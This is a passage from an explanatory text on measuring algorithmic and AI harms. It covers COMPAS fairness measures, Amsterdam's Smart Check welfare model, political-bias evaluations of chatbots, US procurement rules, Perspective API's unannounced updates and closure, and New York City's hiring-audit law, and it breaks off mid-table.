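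Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite early studies of this kind. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study that followed chatbot users over time, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. That prediction alone doesn't show that the companionship caused the decline. The strongest evidence would come from a developer randomly giving some users a version of the chatbot with a better score before releasing it to everyone. The score would be a reasonable guide to harm if those users later did better than the others; otherwise, the developer would have improved the proxy without helping users.

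For the rarest harms, such an experiment has to be very large. Suppose 0.07% of users have a psychotic episode in a year, and a safer version would halve that. Researchers would need roughly 67,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could manage this, but few universities could. Smaller studies could look at more common problems that may come earlier, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. These are also proxies, and researchers would have to show that they lead to the serious harm.

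Researchers doing the follow-up would also have to check the score separately for different groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A metric based mainly on data from adults might predict harm to adults well but miss harm to teenagers.

Even a well-designed study may not settle whether intimacy with AI is harmful. Researchers might find that people who feel close to a chatbot see their friends as often as before and are less lonely. That would give anyone who objected to the intimacy because it isolates people a reason to reconsider, but someone who objects because the affection isn't real could accept every result and still want the metric to count intimacy as a harm.

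## When the parties want incompatible measures

In 2016, two sides used the same court records to reach opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, was racially biased. Scores run from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the program mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

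| Measure | Question | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | What share reoffended? | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did not reoffend, what share had a higher-risk score? | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | Of those who did reoffend, what share had a low score? | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Of those with a higher-risk score, what share reoffended? | 63% | 59% |

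ProPublica, a news organization, concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were rated higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, compared predictive values instead, which were similar for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, equivant's summary of the vendor's reply, rejects the finding of racial bias.

Both sides' measures are reasonable. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which the predictive value describes. ProPublica replied that defendants see things very differently, especially those the software wrongly classifies as future criminals. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

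*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held after the correction, and the two sides would have disagreed even with perfect data.

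### Why the measures can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could have satisfied both sides, because the base rates differed. The proof uses only four quantities: the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Suppose a group has N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Since PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each one it flags correctly. The number of people it wrongly flags is therefore

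(1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, every factor on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

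| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. One option is to flag fewer people in group A. To bring its false positive rate down to 0.13 with the same PPV, the tool could correctly flag only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders, missing the other 70%. Chouldechova found that equalizing the false positive rates in the COMPAS data would have a similar effect. Another option is to wrongly flag more people in group B. If the tool wrongly flagged 210 people in addition to the 210 it flags correctly, group B's error rates would both match group A's, but a flag would be right only 50% of the time in group B, compared with 70% in group A.

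Chouldechova suggests that unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best compromise. A designer could do this by setting a different threshold for each group, but two people with the same score might then get different labels because of their race.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, in which case both false positive rates are zero. Otherwise, greater accuracy reduces it. In the example, raising the PPV to 0.9 without changing the FNR would reduce the false positive rates to about 0.08 and 0.03. Tolerating small differences between groups also helps. Chouldechova found that letting the predictive values in the COMPAS data differ by up to five percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates.

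The result doesn't prove that COMPAS was fair, that ProPublica chose the wrong measure, or that the base rates are correct. Courts want to predict crimes, but the data record arrests, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates may differ even if the groups commit crimes equally often, and that error would affect every fairness measure in the dispute.

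### Amsterdam chooses a measure

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials in Amsterdam had to choose between measures like these when they built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch investigators can demand applicants' bank records and visit their homes unannounced, yet more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

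Amsterdam city staff trained a welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets and any earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The staff then tested whether it treated groups equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model.

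| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of all applicants, what share did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of applicants who did not need investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

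Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate (1 − PPV). The city chose to equalize the false positive share. It reasoned that unjustified investigations are a burden each group should bear equally, whereas the false discovery rate mostly reflects the model's efficiency.

That choice can hide a disparity. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would show no bias. But among applicants who did not need investigating, the model would have flagged 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch, a gap ProPublica would have objected to.

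### The reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had staff recheck the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

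To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigating. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities in the false positive share, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

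Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, and calls this trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Chouldechova proved only that an imperfect tool can't make all the measures equal when base rates differ. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

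An account on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform linked to the city, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the evidence on bias inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, but "inconclusive" may fairly describe the bias results. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men (9%) and 88 of the women (11%). The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference.

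Some of the excess investigations probably happened because more than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

### The objection to the system itself

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and dropped some variables, including age, in response to its criticism, but the council remained opposed. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because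 only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city should use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

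The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Caseworkers took over again, although the city had found biases in their decisions. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the staff.

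A better metric could have answered some of these objections but not others.

| Objection | What a better metric could do |
|---|---|
| Variables such as age may discriminate | Show whether removing them narrows the gaps |
| Migrant women may fare worse than migrants in general | Report wrongful flags for combined groups, although small groups give unreliable rates |
| Nobody can tell whether the model discriminates | Give a clearer answer with a larger pilot and a margin of error |
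| The model is unnecessary | Compare its errors with those of caseworkers on the same applications |
| Searching everyone's data is disproportionate | Count the people investigated for each problem found, but not decide how many is too many |
| The public has no control over the system | Nothing |
| Past data is no basis for judging citizens | Nothing |

The alderman cited a problem with the evidence as his reason for stopping, so better measurement might have changed his decision, but it probably would not have changed the Participation Council's view. Members could have accepted that the model flagged every group equally and still objected to the use of everyone's data. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but she and other advocates thought the city should focus on problems such as the rising cost of living.

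Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that ending the pilot also meant choosing to return to a biased process. If the city had measured caseworkers and the model on the same applications, residents could at least have seen which process led to more wrongful investigations, and who was wrongly investigated under each.

### Two measures of political bias

In the COMPAS dispute, either side could calculate the other's measure from the same counts. Disputes about political bias in chatbots are harder to resolve because people disagree about what neutrality is. No formula connects their measures, so a chatbot that does well on one may do well or badly on another.

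OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measures of political bias within five weeks of each other in 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (LLMs are large language models) defines bias by five faults in a reply: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing to answer for no good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares a chatbot's replies to requests from opposite political sides. Its main score, even-handedness, is high if both replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported by evidence.

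| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics, each topic with five political slants | 1,350 opposing pairs on 150 topics |
| What the judge examines | Each reply | Two replies together |
| Neutrality | Staying objective whatever the slant of the question | Treating opposing requests equally well |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
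| Result | Bias about 30% lower in GPT-5 than in OpenAI's earlier models | Even-handedness from 66% (Llama 4) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The two measures could rate the same chatbot differently. Suppose a chatbot enthusiastically agrees with everyone and repeats a liberal's angry language as readily as a conservative's. Anthropic's main score could be high because the chatbot treats both users equally, although Anthropic's separate count of replies that mention opposing views would probably be low. OpenAI's judge should mark down both replies for amplifying the user's stance.

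Suppose a chatbot gives a conservative three careful paragraphs on immigration and a liberal a few short bullet points, and neither reply takes sides. Both replies might score well on OpenAI's measure, but Anthropic's should penalize the difference in depth.

Anthropic also reported refusals separately. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of replies that acknowledged opposing views (46%). But a higher share may not always be better, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

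### Who objects, and to what

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. But a voter who wants to know whether to trust ChatGPT's political answers needs the rate among those answers. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI does not say how many are political. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 were, it would be 10%.

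Both companies used their own models as the main judge. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the instructions captured neutrality.

The judges differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Whether such a reply is biased depends partly on whether neutrality requires a chatbot to help both sides or only to avoid favouring one.

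Other researchers measure political bias by what users perceive. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the models' instructions produced answers that users considered more neutral and trusted more. This approach gives the public a say, but users can be wrong. If most people believed a false claim about crime, a chatbot that corrected them might seem biased.

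Anthropic acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results. It focused on US politics and single replies, so its scores don't cover long conversations or political disputes in other countries. OpenAI also started with US English, although it reports early signs that the same five faults appear elsewhere.

### What US federal buyers ask for

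These measures have commercial consequences because the US government now requires neutrality from the language models it buys. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". An executive order of July 2025 set out two principles, and the White House budget office told agencies how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

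Agencies must request four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may also request the results of bias evaluations, and OMB gives testing with pairs of political prompts as an example. But OMB doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score, so a vendor could submit results from either OpenAI's kind of measure or Anthropic's. Neither measure could show whether a developer built in a slant intentionally, because both test only the model's replies.

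Agencies are supposed to make these requirements a condition of the contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow its requirements for those systems where feasible. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the policy's aim but objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organization and others argued that xAI's Grok violated the policy, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. These findings are compatible even if they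 concern the same version of Grok, because the score is evidence about neutrality and many of Hickok's examples concern truth-seeking. A chatbot can give Democrats and Republicans equally good essays on health care and still say false things about history.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, has written its own contract clause. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the March draft allowed the government to stop using a system that violated the principles and to seek removal costs from the contractor. It also gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. People who consider inclusion part of fairness could see that wording as partisan, while supporters of the wording could see it as correcting an existing slant.

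GSA revised the draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking, with an effective date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent guidance supporting the two principles to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

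### Ways to choose between measures

A law can decide which measure everyone it covers must use. Chouldechova notes that statistical parity may suit hiring or university admissions, where the law can require equal proportions from different groups. New York City already requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. But a law that only requires systems to be "neutral" or "unbiased", as the federal principles do, leaves the choice of measure to whoever designs the test.

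How a score is used can also be a reason to prefer one measure. When a high score brings punishment, there is a strong reason to care about false positives. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives a long sentence to everyone with a high score and a short one to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the sentences were 12 months and zero, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended got about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended (12 × 0.214).

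When a high score brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, the false negative rate matters more because it measures how often people who should get help miss out. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator, so the city might reasonably choose a different measure of fairness.

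The parties can also estimate the cost of each kind of error. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't. Suppose one tool wrongly flags 150 people and misses 100 reoffenders, while another wrongly flags 50 and misses 120. If a missed reoffender costs 2.6 times as much as a wrongful flag, the total costs are 410 and 362, and the second tool is better. If the ratio is 15, the totals are 1,650 and 1,850, and the first is better. The totals are equal at a ratio of 5, so people who accept the published range could still disagree about which tool to use. The totals also don't show whether one group receives most of the wrongful flags, so anyone concerned about equality needs a separate measure.

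Voters or their representatives can also choose the metric, and they can reject the system itself. Amsterdam's elected council learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, after years of development. An earlier vote would have let the council decide whether to profile applicants at all before staff spent years trying to do so fairly. However, most voters never apply for welfare, and a majority might accept a burden that falls on other people. Giving the Participation Council a veto would have protected applicants better, but it would also have let an unelected committee overrule the city on public spending.

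When no single measure has enough support, developers can report several and state what each one measures. A small table can hold Smart Check's four figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and show that the gap in the false discovery rate runs in the opposite direction from the others. A chatbot's developer could publish OpenAI's scores, Anthropic's scores and users' perceptions side by side, preferably with an outside organization running the tests. Publishing them together makes it harder to advertise only the most flattering result. A city or government agency that has to approve or reject a system should decide, before seeing the results, which measure takes priority and how large a gap it will accept.

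## Revising a measure without losing the ability to compare

Harm metrics usually need revising before long, because people invent new insults, raters find cases that the rubric overlooked, and engineers discover mistakes in the scorer. A revision can fix these problems, but readers then can't tell whether a new number differs from the old one because the system changed or because the measure did. OpenAI, for instance, warned that its later figures on users in distress might not be comparable with its first ones.

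### Epistemic iteration

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, examines how scientists improved their thermometers before anyone had a correct one to check them against. Chang calls the process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect measure to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The HPS Podcast summarizes the idea more generally, saying that inquiry starts without a solid foundation but can use its results to correct its starting point.

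People came to trust early thermometers, for example, partly because the readings agreed with touch, and could then use them to correct it. A cool bath feels warm to a hand that has just been in ice water, but a thermometer shows that the bath is cool. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo points out that a thermometer's simplicity hides the harder question of what scientists had to stabilize before they could put a number on heat.

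In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better. This was a good reason to prefer them as a standard, though it didn't prove that they were correct.

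Evaluators can check a harm metric by comparing how different judges apply the same written definition, but this comparison cannot show whether pitying a disabled person is demeaning.

When people dispute a definition because their values differ, evidence about whether it serves its purpose can help correct it. For example, toxicity has been defined as rude language likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. Anyone who adopted the definition because they thought toxic posts drive people away has a reason to reconsider it, whatever their politics.

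Someone who accepts a definition may also find that they cannot accept how it classifies a particular reply, and must then change either the definition or their mind about the reply. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the balance people reach by adjusting both. Something a little like this happened in the New York workshops on erasure, where a participant's example about mahjong led the researchers to propose a new pattern.

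However, two people can each reach this kind of balance and still hold different definitions. Replacing one person's definition with the other's changes what the metric measures rather than correcting an error, and readers need to know that.

### One definition of toxicity for everyone

Perspective API is an unusually well-documented example of a harm metric that changed without its users being told when. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 as a free service that other programs can use. A newspaper or researcher sends it a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1, estimating how likely a reader is to find it toxic. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to silence. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

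Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. At least ten crowdworkers labelled each comment that Jigsaw used for training, without seeing the rest of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the workers' instructions were looser than the public definition, since workers could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. A rude joke that kept everyone talking could therefore get a high score without meeting Jigsaw's definition.

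A single definition of toxicity also hides differences between readers, and one score can't match the judgement of every group. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

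### Updates that nobody announced

Jigsaw retrained Perspective periodically, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But it told users it couldn't announce every update, and it gave them no way to request an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts to find out how this affected published results.

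RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 99,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with abuse. When the set was published in 2020, Perspective gave 21,744 of the openings a toxicity score above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic. In February 2023 it scored only 11,676 of them above 0.5, a fall of 46%, although the text had not changed.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The sentence "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020, presumably because the scorer matched "Semen" to the English word, and 0.01 in 2023. The score for a question about developing an internet-connected (IoT) product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for several openings with unusual swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. People with very different views of toxicity could accept most of these changes as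 corrections.

The corrections still made comparisons misleading. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each of its 37 models when the model was added, so its ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' replies about six months after HELM began, the toxicity rate changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. The table shows four of the models, with the least toxic model ranked first.

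| Model | Toxic replies, published | Toxic replies, rescored | Rank, published | Rank, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

The third model dropped three places because others moved past it, though its own rate did not change. The models at the top of the ranking barely moved.

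Methods for reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper introducing one method, UDDIA, compared it with older methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods with the same version of the scoring tool, UDDIA looked worse relative to most of the older methods than it had in the original paper.

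### German text scored as more toxic

Scores from the same version of a measure can also be impossible to compare across groups. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on English translations of them. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

To check whether translation software had softened the insults, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into English, and the scores hardly changed. Italian tweets translated into German scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher, although little abuse would be expected in them. More than 10% of tweets from German-speaking countries received one of a few exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model rather than greater rudeness among German speakers.

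At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Researchers had also used Perspective to compare countries. One study of messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory reported that German messages were more toxic than English ones, but some or all of that difference may have come from Perspective itself. Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause, because only Google could inspect the model.

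### What the closure leaves behind

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool now that AI has advanced, and offers users no help in moving to another one.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that depended on Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data, while 18 criticized it.

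Developers used Perspective to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, so the filter removes too much of it, and a test that relies on the same scores can't reveal the loss. Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's labels and judged them by Perspective's scores. Epistemic iteration fails here because a new measure can't correct an old one if it scores highest when it repeats the old one's mistakes.

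To preserve a point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. They recorded the time of each request because Perspective does not show its version number. The archive includes scores for RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers now have scores for the same texts from 2020, 2023 and 2026. It doesn't include the texts, partly for privacy, and some posts may disappear from their original sources.

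Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective.

| Requirement | What the people who maintain the measure should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how much people agree |
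| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from companies and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Publish the model, its training data and the annotation rules |
| Legitimacy | Define the harm with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish outside audits and the changes made in response |
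| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions |

They consider seven of the ten requirements suitable for any shared measure. Of the other three, uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people dispute the concept, and contextuality is specific to abusive language. They know of no existing toxicity classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, has a setting that always points to the latest model, so the scorer can change while its name stays the same.

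These requirements come from the failures of a single tool, and nobody has tested them by building a replacement. Some of them also conflict. A scorer that takes account of speakers and their targets needs more personal data, which makes openness riskier. Communities that help define a harm may want to redefine it every few years, and each change breaks the series of comparable results. Version numbers mark these breaks, but researchers can compare results across them only if somebody can still run the old version or has saved its scores.

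### A revision in public

New York City revised a measure of hiring bias much more openly. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to choose or score job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool each year and must publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued draft rules for the audits, revised them twice and held two public hearings, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*.

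The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's result with that of the most successful group. For tools that score applicants, the first draft of the rule, in September 2022, compared average scores. After the first round of comments, the December 2022 draft instead compared the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The final rule of April 2023 kept that formula, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out step by step.

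The choice of formula can change the result a great deal. The table applies both to the same 20 invented applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 62, 58, 50, 45 | 88, 72, 66, 59, 57, 56, 55, 54, 52, 41 | |
| First draft: average score | 68 | 60 | 60/68 ≈ 0.88 |
| Final rule: share above the median of 60.5 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 |

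US regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Group B passes under the first formula and fails badly under the second. *Local Law 144* (Filippi and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in real data. In one of its examples, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.84 with averages and 0.72 with the median.

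One good argument for the change, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of fairness, is that a vendor could have passed the first test simply by changing the scale. Adding 100 points to every score would keep the ranking of applicants the same, but it would raise the averages to 168 and 160 and the first ratio to 0.95. The second ratio would still be 0.43.

The final formula also has a weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

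The city changed the formula before it began enforcing the law in July 2023, so it had no long series of official results to convert. It also left a public record of the arguments. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of the tools it covers. Outsiders could not have traced different groups' influence on Perspective in this way.

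### What the hiring audits reported

Even a carefully revised formula may not produce comparable results if auditors interpret it differently. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 54% included a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the most successful one. Some auditors, for example, had left groups out when choosing the comparison group.

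Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group the ratio describes. In this extreme case, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, 28% could fall below 0.8.

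An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found only 13 audit reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This seems much better than the later result, but the two are compatible because the earlier figure is a share of ratios, while the later one counts audits with any low ratio. An audit with one of its 20 ratios below 0.8 would have a 95% pass rate by the first method but count as a failure by the second.

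The audits also make it hard to track change over time. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Many audits gave no version number for the tool, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a different ratio in 2024 reflected a new tool, new applicants or neither. They recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive and keep the old ones online.

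The city also did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Missing audits are hard to interpret because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A rise in the average impact ratio could therefore mean that hiring had become fairer or that employers with bad results had stopped publishing.

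### A bridge study

A bridge study scores the same outputs with the old and new versions of a measure. Suppose a company reported last year that 8% of its chatbot's replies were harmful. This year it has a new chatbot and a new scorer, and the rate is 5%. The company runs the new scorer on last year's replies and gets 4%, so the rate rose from 4% to 5% when both years are scored the same way.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
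|---|---|---|
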